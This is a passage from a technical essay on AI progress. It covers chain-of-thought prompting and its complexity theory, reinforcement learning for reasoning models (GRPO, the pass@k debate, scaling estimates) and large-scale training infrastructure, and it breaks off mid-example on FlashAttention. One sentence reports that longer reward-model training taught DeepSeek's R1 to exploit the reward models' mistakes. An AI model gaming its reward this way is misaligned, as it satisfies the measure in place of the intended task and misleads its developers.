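Writing out steps lowered the scores of most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues concluded that the gains appear at around 100 billion, but in their own results, writing out steps tripled PaLM's GSM8K score at 62 billion parameters and raised its MultiArith score even at 8 billion. The PaLM figures are also a better guide to the effect of size than the GPT-3 figures because, as Kojima and colleagues note, the largest GPT-3 model in these tests was fine-tuned on different data from the smaller ones.

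*NN Inner Monologue* offers a simple model of the threshold. If a model gets each step of a problem right with probability p, it gets all n steps right with probability p^n. For five steps, that is 95% when p is 0.99, 59% when p is 0.9, and 3% when p is 0.5. For a small model, writing out five steps mostly adds five chances to make a mistake. This matches Wei and colleagues' finding that small models' answers were fluent but illogical and often never reached a result.

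The PaLM scores also give a rough compute-equivalent gain for chain-of-thought prompting, meaning how many times more training compute would improve direct answers as much. With chain-of-thought prompting, the 62-billion-parameter model beat the 540-billion-parameter model's direct answers on both benchmarks. Google trained the two on nearly the same amount of text, so the larger model used about 8.7 times the compute, and the gain at 62 billion parameters was greater than 8.7. At 8 billion parameters, the gain on GSM8K was slightly below 1, meaning that the prompting slightly lowered the score.

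### The theoretical case that it is more than a trick

Computer scientists have since proved that written steps enlarge the set of problems a transformer can solve. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems using a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. TC⁰ includes adding, multiplying and sorting numbers.

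In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), the same two researchers worked out what written steps add for an input of n tokens:

- About log n steps add little.
- A number of steps proportional to n lets a transformer follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, including the repeated swaps of five variables that it cannot track indefinitely in one pass.
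- If the number of steps can be any fixed power of n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Two other groups reached compatible results. Feng and colleagues (2023) showed that a transformer of constant size can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations if it writes out the derivation. They also showed that a transformer answering in one pass would have to grow faster than any power of the input's length to do either. Li and colleagues (2024) showed that a transformer can simulate any logic circuit with T gates by writing out T steps.

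One of Li and colleagues' test problems was repeated squaring, in which a number is squared, divided by a fixed divisor and replaced by the remainder, again and again. Starting from 5 with a divisor of 253, the results are 25, 119, 246, 49 and 124. If the divisor is very large and its factors are unknown, nobody knows how to find the hundredth result much faster than by computing the 99 before it. Cryptographers have built time-lock puzzles on this difficulty. A transformer that writes down each result only has to do one squaring at a time, but one that answers immediately has to do all the squarings in one pass through its layers.

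These proofs assume that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, growing only with log n. Merrill and Sabharwal's results for n steps or more also assume a slightly modified form of normalization. The claim that one-pass transformers cannot do certain tasks depends on the unproved conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up. The positive results show that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them. In practice, according to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a written workspace grows with the computation and can become hard to use reliably over long sequences.

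The theorems also don't fully explain the 2022 scores. They concern problems of unlimited length, but a GSM8K problem takes two to eight steps and GPT-3 has 96 layers. Long addition is in TC⁰, so a transformer could in principle do it in one pass, yet Nye's models learned it only with a scratchpad. Much of the early gain probably came because small steps are easier to learn than whole solutions. Training text contains many small sums such as 23 − 20, but few long problems followed immediately by the right answer. The limit on one-pass computation matters more as problems get longer.

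### Where prompting for steps helps

The gains were uneven from the start. In Kojima and colleagues' tests, adding "Let's think step by step" lowered the score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions, the effect depended on the wording of the prompt used to extract the answer. The phrase raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8% with one wording and lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% with another.

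*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. In the published results, chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought and 56.1 without. On the MMLU exam, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where the question or the model's answer contained an equals sign. Chain-of-thought helped mainly with carrying out calculations, and models did even better on those when they passed the problem to a conventional solver.

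By 2025, asking for steps had also become less useful because developers were training models to write them unprompted. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke and colleagues (2025) asked several models 198 graduate-level science questions, 25 times each. An instruction to think step by step raised the scores of two OpenAI models trained to reason, o3-mini and o4-mini, by about 3 percentage points and lowered that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 3. It also made the reasoning models take 20% to 80% longer to answer. Some older models still gained more than 10 points. These results are evidence against the prompt but not against written reasoning, which the reasoning models already produced without being asked.

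### Chain-of-thought on the five tests

1. *Novelty: low.* Ling's team had the idea in 2017, and GPT-3's users had a working version in 2020. Wei and colleagues' contribution was to show that a few ordinary-language examples worked across many tasks and models.

2. *Size: large for multi-step problems in large models, and close to zero elsewhere.* A compute-equivalent gain of more than 8.7 from eight examples is remarkable for the price. But it applies to arithmetic, and most other tasks gained little.

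3. *Trend: no clear break in 2022.* PaLM's 56.9% on GSM8K only just beat the previous record of 55%, held by a fine-tuned GPT-3 that also wrote out its steps and had a second network to check them. Pretraining loss could not change, since nobody had retrained the model. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists chain-of-thought among the landmark discoveries behind today's models but dates it to 2024, when developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length.

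4. *Timing: close to inevitable once GPT-3 existed.* Game players and several research groups arrived at it within two years, and trying it cost almost nothing. Before GPT-3, the same idea had failed on ordinary networks, so the missing ingredient was a large enough model.

5. *Possibility: yes, and the argument is stronger than for RLHF.* Extra pretraining can make a one-pass answer more accurate, but if the complexity conjecture holds, no fixed number of layers is enough for problems that keep getting longer. Written text is one way around this limit and may not be the only one: Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that reuses layers within a pass.

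## Reinforcement learning for reasoning, 2024 to 2026

A prompt can get a model to write out its steps, but it doesn't improve the model's skill at choosing them. In 2024 developers began training that skill with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the first prominent result, o1, that September but gave few details of the method. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a full training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

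### DeepSeek's training loop

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero. It started from the company's V3 base model and skipped instruction tuning, so people supplied no examples of reasoning at this stage. Each training step used 32 questions, and for each question the procedure was:

1. *Sample.* The model writes 16 answers, each with some reasoning and a final result.
2. *Check.* A program compares the result with the known solution or, for code, runs it on test cases. Correct answers earn a reward, and so does keeping to the required format.
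3. *Compare.* An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) works out how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group.
4. *Update.* The algorithm shifts the parameters to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

If answer i earns a reward of r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r))/std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Take a group of four, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and nothing for format:

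| Correct answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 4 of 4 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rare success therefore affects training more than a common one. The model learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong, because none of its answers scores better than the others.

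For the update, let ρ_i be the probability of answer i under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. GRPO maximizes the group average of

min(ρ_i·A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_i) − β·D_i

The clip function keeps ρ_i between 1−ε and 1+ε. If ε is 0.2, a correct answer with an advantage of 1.73 contributes at most 1.2 × 1.73, or 2.08, so making it more than 1.2 times as likely in one update doesn't increase the objective further. The last term penalizes drift from a reference model, as in RLHF. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a second network to predict the reward an answer should get. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which is simpler and takes less compute.

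Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often. The rewards favored correct results, and longer reasoning produced more of them, so these behaviors developed without being rewarded directly.

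The reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, only 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain the base model, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in several stages. DeepSeek started with thousands of readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary training on selected answers. A reward for staying in one language made R1's answers slightly less accurate but easier to read. For general requests, DeepSeek used reward models like those in RLHF, but only in the last 400 steps, because longer training taught R1 to exploit the reward models' mistakes.

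### OpenAI's two curves

On the same AIME exam, OpenAI reported 9% for GPT-4o and 74% for o1 with one answer per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scorer to choose among 1,000 raised it to 93%.

OpenAI also published two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to answer. Accuracy rose steadily in both charts, which showed compute on a logarithmic axis without numbers. The charts suggested that more compute at either stage could improve accuracy without a larger pretraining run.

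A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored much higher on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics when it was allowed more attempts at each one. It scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, the limit for human contestants, and 362 points with 10,000, enough for a gold medal.

### Predecessors and near-simultaneous releases

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had already combined the main elements, learning first from human games and then from games against itself, where the rules decide who won. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes combining language models with this kind of learning as a long-standing "holy grail" for leading laboratories.

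STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, applied a simpler loop to language models. The model wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer, then repeated the process. When the model failed a problem, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. STaR thus included sampling, checking and updating, though it learned only from successes and used a model with 6 billion parameters.

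Other researchers thought the final answer was too crude a signal and turned to process supervision, in which people or models grade each step of a solution. OpenAI collected about 800,000 such grades in 2023 and found that a scorer trained on them was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers. DeepSeek's result made this look less necessary, since R1-Zero learned long reasoning without having its steps graded.

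DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024 in its work on a mathematics model. In November, Ai2's Tülu 3 introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It came two months after OpenAI announced o1, but before R1.

R1 followed on January 20, 2025, the same month as Kimi k1.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February. Every team knew that OpenAI had made the approach work, so these releases weren't fully independent discoveries. But because OpenAI had kept its algorithm and o1's raw reasoning secret, competitors had to work out the method themselves, and several did so within six months.

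Many of the parts were available by 2022. One likely reason for the delay is that the loop works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, a group of 16 attempts has only a 0.16% chance of containing a correct answer. At a success rate of one in 20, the chance is 56%. Stronger base models brought many more problems into that range. Laboratories also needed systems that could generate millions of long answers.

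### Does the training create ability or select it?

In RLHF, the ideal result is a reweighting of answers the starting model could already give. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether the same is true of RLVR. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. If the training creates ability, the trained model should stay ahead of the base model however large k is.

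The trained models led with one try per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. The pattern held in mathematics, programming and visual problems. On AIME, the base model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model could.

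A model can get better on average and still lose coverage, the share of problems it solves within k tries. If its success rate on a problem is p per try, its chance of solving that problem within k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| | Problem A, one try | Problem B, one try | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

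With many attempts at each problem, the base model could reach some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems. The base model also assigned high probability to the answers of the model trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning seemed to make the base model more reliable without teaching it new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning, did expand the range of problems the model could solve given enough attempts.

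Two other results from 2025 supported the same conclusion. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards assigned at random. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from behaviors the model already had, such as writing its reasoning as code. But the effect was largely absent in Llama and OLMo models. Later work by Wu and colleagues suggested that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included many of the test problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards helped. Yue's team relied heavily on Qwen2.5 models, so memorized problems may have helped their base models too, though they saw the same pattern with Llama.

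In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du improved a base model's reasoning without any training. They raised the model's probability for each full answer to a power, rescaled the results, and drew answers from the new distribution. If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, raising both to the fourth power and rescaling gives 0.84 and 0.16. The method nearly matched GRPO on MATH-500 and beat it on a coding test, but it needed far more computation for each answer than a GRPO-trained model does. The result is still good evidence that much of the gain from reinforcement learning is already present in the base model's probabilities.

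#### Replies from longer training and from 2026

One objection was that academic training runs were too short. Nvidia's ProRL trained a small model for about 2,000 steps and reported that coverage grew, mainly on tasks where the base model did badly.

Results from 2026 are more mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the familiar crossover in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concluded that the training does not expand ability. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve but gained another 5.4%. Although this is a net loss, the gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that the trained model can solve only a subset of the problems the base model can.

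Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model through 13 checkpoints. The share of GSM8K problems it solved at least once in 256 tries rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They took this as proof that the model already had the knowledge, but Yue's team would have expected new ability to produce such a rise. Their stronger evidence is that the model's internal signals for detecting mistakes in reasoning hardly changed during training.

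*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that coverage falls as a side effect of further training on problems the model has already solved. This training does almost nothing for pass@256 and narrows the range of the model's answers, so total coverage can fall even while the model learns to solve new problems. A large enough share of the problems beyond the base model's reach became solvable during training to make this plausible, though the base model would also solve a few problems it had just missed if given a fresh set of tries. In a second, more convincing experiment, training only on problems with no successes in eight initial attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

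Earlier training may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first been trained on correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only sharpened it. Earlier training can't be the whole explanation, because Yue's team also started from base models in mathematics and saw coverage fall. They allowed many more tries per question, and the loss often appeared only beyond 32 tries.

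In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the most useful attempt to reconcile these results. They trained Qwen and Gemma models on 48,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics tests, pass@1 usually rose while pass@1024 fell. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, which the Qwen model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

They then compared the methods that the Qwen model used before and after training, with 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer methods per question, 2.66 on average against 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, the base model always compared positions in a text pair by pair, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is faster.

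Cheng and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that changing the probabilities of existing methods is enough to lower or raise coverage. Coverage falls if training suppresses a method that some problems need, and rises if it makes a very rare method common. The base model may already have used binary search in one try in a thousand. Pass@k therefore can't show whether reinforcement learning creates ability, because making a sufficiently rare method common can produce the same scores as creating a new one.

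The difference also matters less for long problems. If a problem takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.8, it will solve the whole problem about once in 70,000 tries. If practice on shorter problems raises the probability per step to 0.98, it will succeed more than a third of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve problems that it could not have solved before in any practical number of tries.

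There is strong evidence that short training runs on familiar mathematics mainly select among solutions the base model could already produce. It doesn't show that the method can only do this, since coverage has grown in several experiments where the base model started out weak. These experiments used small or medium-sized models and a few hundred to a few thousand steps, so their results may not apply to training commercial models.

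### How large is the effect?

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the gain from reasoning models as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. They used a fitted curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's older models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1's gain over GPT-4o was about ninefold. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, their central estimate was tenfold, with a range from 1 to 100 times.

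The range is wide because the researchers had to guess which base model some reasoning models came from, and they had few models for the curve. The gain also grows with the length of the answers, so it has no single value. The researchers could separate the effects of training and longer thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because users can switch its extended thinking on and off. The two contributed about equally, which would be roughly a factor of three each. The longer thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

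GPT-4.5 provides a rough check on the tenfold estimate. It used about ten times GPT-4's training compute and scored 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the older and presumably much smaller o1 scored 142.7. This suggests that the estimate is not too high, at least for the kinds of tasks the index measures.

Progress also became faster. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Epoch counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the 14 points also include everything else that improved in those years, such as better pretraining.

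A separate Epoch AI analysis found that progress sped up on three of four measures: the index, the length of task that models can complete in METR's tests, and a combined score from mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines fitted these three best, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. A single line fitted the fourth measure, based on the machine-learning coding test WeirdML V2. That test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. It also had just a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect. The three measures that showed faster progress mainly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Ho and Berg likewise saw almost no benefit in creative writing or in guessing where a photograph was taken.

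The date of the break is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put it in April 2024, five months before o1, and dated a similar break in METR's measure to October. A fitted date can easily be off by a few months, but reasoning models can't explain a speedup that began before their release. Laboratories were putting more effort into reinforcement learning by April, which may explain part of the speedup.

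*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) covers 19 reasoning models with published parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts each model's index score from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace (95% interval 35% to 75%) did not depend on a better base model.

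Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of that half, which also includes the effects of better post-training data, longer answers, and any skill that open models picked up by training on the output of stronger ones. The estimate is still valuable because it doesn't depend on how models are classified, and because Ivanov got nearly the same result when measuring loss on code, web pages or other text.

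### A new idea, or a second place to spend compute?

*o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls o1 the simplest possible way to add search to a language model. On this reading, reinforcement learning fits the pure-scaling view well, because the method is simple and the gains come from more compute. The view then depends on how well the method turns that compute into ability.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning converts compute into performance poorly. He compared the slopes of OpenAI's two charts for o1. A hundredfold increase in compute for answering raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At half the slope, reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times the compute, rather than 100 times, to go from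 20% to 80%. The chart for o3, o1's successor, showed a similar rate, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

Ord then compared this with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggest that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the typical step between GPT generations, improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times more compute to answer. Matching that gain through reinforcement learning would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. One reason for the difference is that pretraining gives a model something to learn from at every token, while reinforcement learning gives it a single reward after thousands of tokens.

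The early gains required little extra compute because reinforcement learning started from such a small base. If o1's reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as its pretraining, ten times as much would still be only 10%. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argued that tenfold increases every few months would soon use up the available compute, after which growth would fall to the general rate of about fourfold a year.

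In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agreed with much of this but doubted the figure of 10,000, because it rests on a few points read off charts with unlabelled axes. It also noted that better methods can make the curve steeper. Although long answers are expensive at first, the cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling roughly five- to tenfold a year.

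The best public evidence on methods comes from Khatri and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing recipes. They found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting accuracy, A the ceiling, C the compute, C_mid the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. If a model starts at 0.21 with a ceiling of 0.61 and B is 1, it reaches 0.41 at C_mid, 0.57 at ten times that, and 0.606 at a hundred times. More compute then adds almost nothing to accuracy, so any large further gain requires a higher ceiling.

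Both sides of the scaling dispute can cite the ScaleRL study. Its recipe, a careful selection of existing methods, behaved so regularly that the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run predicted the second. But recipes differed in their performance ceilings, and some that looked best in small runs fell behind in large ones. Most popular refinements changed only how quickly a model approached its ceiling. One of the largest gains came from computing the network's final layer with more precise numbers, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Few people would call that a new idea, but no amount of compute would have replaced it. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, so reinforcement learning still depends partly on pretraining.

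These curves describe an 8-billion-parameter model on problems like those it trained on, and they show when a recipe stops improving the model on a fixed set of problems. Developers can add harder problems and new kinds of task, and Epoch AI thinks they have.

Progress has not slowed, though Ord's argument might lead one to expect that it would. From GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best index score rose from 150.3 to 162.5, faster than its average rate since o1. Ord's estimate could still be right, because base models improved quickly in 2026 and laboratories may have found better ways to train. But the rise suggests that poor returns from one training method don't reliably predict the field's overall pace.

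Reinforcement learning for reasoning is therefore best described as a new way to use compute to improve models, one that took some invention to develop and continuing work to keep producing gains. Rewarding correct answers was an old idea, but the important discovery was that this simple method could produce long, self-correcting reasoning when the base model was strong enough.

### Scores on the five tests

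1. *Novelty: low for the parts, moderate for the result.* AlphaGo and STaR contained most of the loop, and InstructGPT had already applied reinforcement learning to a large language model. Few people had shown that checking only the final answer would be enough.

2. *Size: about tenfold on mathematics and science, and little on some other tasks.* The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers this probably the largest single leap of recent years and expects the gain to grow with scale, but notes that nobody has measured how it varies with compute.

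3. *Trend: yes, and more clearly than for the other three advances.* Three of Epoch's four measures sped up at about the right time. How much of the change is due to the training is less certain, because developers also lengthened answers and improved base models.

4. *Timing: close to inevitable by 2024.* Several laboratories had the parts, and competitors matched the approach within months despite OpenAI's secrecy. Without o1 as proof that it worked, a delay of about a year seems plausible.

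5. *Possibility: probably yes for long problems.* Repeated sampling from a base model recovers much of the gain on short ones. For tasks with many dependent steps, the number of tries needed soon becomes unaffordable, and a larger pretraining run is an expensive substitute, as GPT-4.5 showed.

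## Systems and infrastructure engineering

Each of these advances reached its full effect only on large clusters of chips, and doubling the number of chips does not automatically double the useful work done. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training). According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the run had a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, and each GPU performed about 400 trillion a second. At that speed, a single GPU would need about 3,000 years to complete the run.

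A single H100 GPU couldn't start training a 405-billion-parameter model, because the model doesn't fit in its memory. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient (the adjustment computed from the latest text), and 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages kept by the training algorithm. For 405 billion parameters that is 6.5 terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Engineers therefore have to spread the model over at least 81 GPUs, and over more in practice, because intermediate results also take up memory. The GPUs then spend time waiting for data from one another. Some of them break, and rounding errors can ruin a run without stopping it.

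### Utilization

Utilization is the number of useful operations a chip performs per second, divided by its theoretical maximum. Useful operations are those that the model's mathematics requires, so repeating a calculation to save memory doesn't count.

DeepSeek-V3, the base model behind R1, makes a good example. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining, from which utilization follows in four steps:

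1. Useful operations: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.29 × 10^24.
2. GPU-seconds: 2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600 = 9.59 × 10^9.
3. Speed per GPU: 3.29 × 10^24 / 9.59 × 10^9 = 343 trillion operations a second.
4. Utilization: 343/989 = 35%, where 989 trillion is the chip's maximum in 16-bit arithmetic.

DeepSeek's own measurement, reported in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), was somewhat higher, at 39%. The formula 6ND leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention. Including it raises the count from 222 billion operations per token to about 250 billion, and the calculation above then also gives 39%. Counting even the comparisons that the mask removes gives 44%. The percentage also depends on the chip's assumed maximum speed. DeepSeek did most of the multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, where the chip can go twice as fast, and the same run would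 look much less efficient measured against that limit.

### Dividing a model among thousands of chips

The simplest way to use many GPUs is data parallelism. Each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch, which is the text used for one update of the parameters. The GPUs then combine their gradients, so every copy makes the same update. This speeds up training but doesn't reduce the memory each GPU needs to hold the model.

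ZeRO, a method that researchers at Microsoft introduced around 2020, removes the duplication. In its mildest form, it splits the training algorithm's 12 bytes per parameter across the copies. In its fullest form, it splits the parameters too, and each GPU fetches a layer just before using it and discards it afterwards. According to *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, which draws on a lecture by the engineer Horace He, this requires 50% more communication than plain data parallelism. The notes recommend this method as the default until the cluster becomes too large for it.

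Overlapping communication with computing fails in large clusters because computing time shrinks as GPUs are added, while communication time hardly changes. Suppose an update takes 8 seconds of computing on 1,000 GPUs and 2 seconds of communication, which can happen at the same time. On 4,000 GPUs, both take 2 seconds. On 8,000, computing takes 1 second but communication still takes 2, so the extra 4,000 GPUs save no time and utilization halves.

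Two other methods divide the model itself. Tensor parallelism splits each large matrix, so eight GPUs might each multiply the same input by an eighth of the columns. They have to exchange results inside every layer, so engineers usually keep them in one server, where the connections are fastest. Pipeline parallelism gives successive groups of layers, called stages, to different GPUs. The last GPUs are idle at the start of each update until results reach them, and the first are idle in the middle while later stages process the batch. If the model is split into p stages and the batch into m smaller batches, the ratio of idle time to working time is (p − 1)/m. With 16 stages and 16 small batches, the ratio is 15/16, so the GPUs would be idle almost as long as they worked. Giving each GPU four smaller groups of layers from different depths of the model cuts the ratio to 15/64, or 23%, but adds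 communication.

Meta combined all of these. In the main configuration, the eight GPUs in a server shared each layer and 16 servers formed a pipeline, so 128 GPUs held one copy of the model. Another 127 groups of the same size each held their own copy and trained on different text. Each GPU handled about 3.2 billion parameters, which at 16 bytes each would fill 51 of its 80 gigabytes. Dividing the part of this memory used by the training algorithm among the 128 copies reduces the total to 13 gigabytes per GPU. Utilization was 43% on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384, so doubling the number of GPUs nearly doubled the training speed.

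DeepSeek had fewer chips and slower connections. Its H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules, exchange data within a server at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. V3 also sends each token to eight specialised sub-networks, called experts, which sit on different servers. As a result, communication took about as long as computation. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe that pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another, so one computes while the other communicates. DualPipe removed nearly all the delay from communication, which could otherwise have wasted half the cluster's capacity.

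DualPipe also fed batches in from both ends of the pipeline, which required keeping two copies of the parameters. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that later work found the two-way feed unnecessary.

### Fewer bits and less memory traffic

Engineers can also reduce the time and memory each operation takes. Compared with 16-bit arithmetic, the 8-bit arithmetic in V3 doubles the theoretical speed and halves the memory needed for the numbers, but 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range. The software therefore rescales each block of numbers so that the largest just fits, and one very large value can shrink the rest toward zero. DeepSeek gave every group of 128 values passing between layers its own scale, so a very large value affects only its own group. The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2%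 in a test with sums of 4,096 terms. To reduce these errors, DeepSeek's software moved the partial sums to 32-bit storage after every 128 terms. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit version's.

Mistakes of this kind are hard to notice because training continues despite them. According to a second-hand account in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, GPT-4's training went badly at first because the GPUs were adding up gradients in a 16-bit format. That format can't represent odd numbers above 2,048, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and a computer that starts from zero and adds 1 ten thousand times gets 2,048 instead of 10,000.

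FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, saves time by moving less data. In a Llama 3 layer with 128 attention heads, a passage of 8,192 tokens produces 8.6 billion attention scores, which take up 17 gigabytes at two bytes each. The fast memory on a GPU chip holds only tens of megabytes. Ordinary software therefore writes the scores to the GPU's slower main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes out the weights, and reads those back for the weighted sum. The arithmetic units are idle for much of the time these transfers take.

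FlashAttention divides the queries, keys and values into tiles small enough for the GPU's fast memory and finishes its work on each tile before loading the next. This is difficult because the softmax divides by a total over all the scores, including those the GPU has not yet computed. FlashAttention therefore uses a running softmax. For each query, the GPU keeps the highest score so far, the total of the exponentiated scores, and the weighted sum of the values. If a later tile contains a higher score, the GPU rescales both sums to match.

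The word "barked" in the earlier example had scores of 0.71, 2.83 and 2.12 for "The", "dog" and "barked", with values (1, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2). Suppose the first tile contains only "The":

1. After the first tile, the highest score is 0.71, the total is 1, and the weighted sum is (1, 0).
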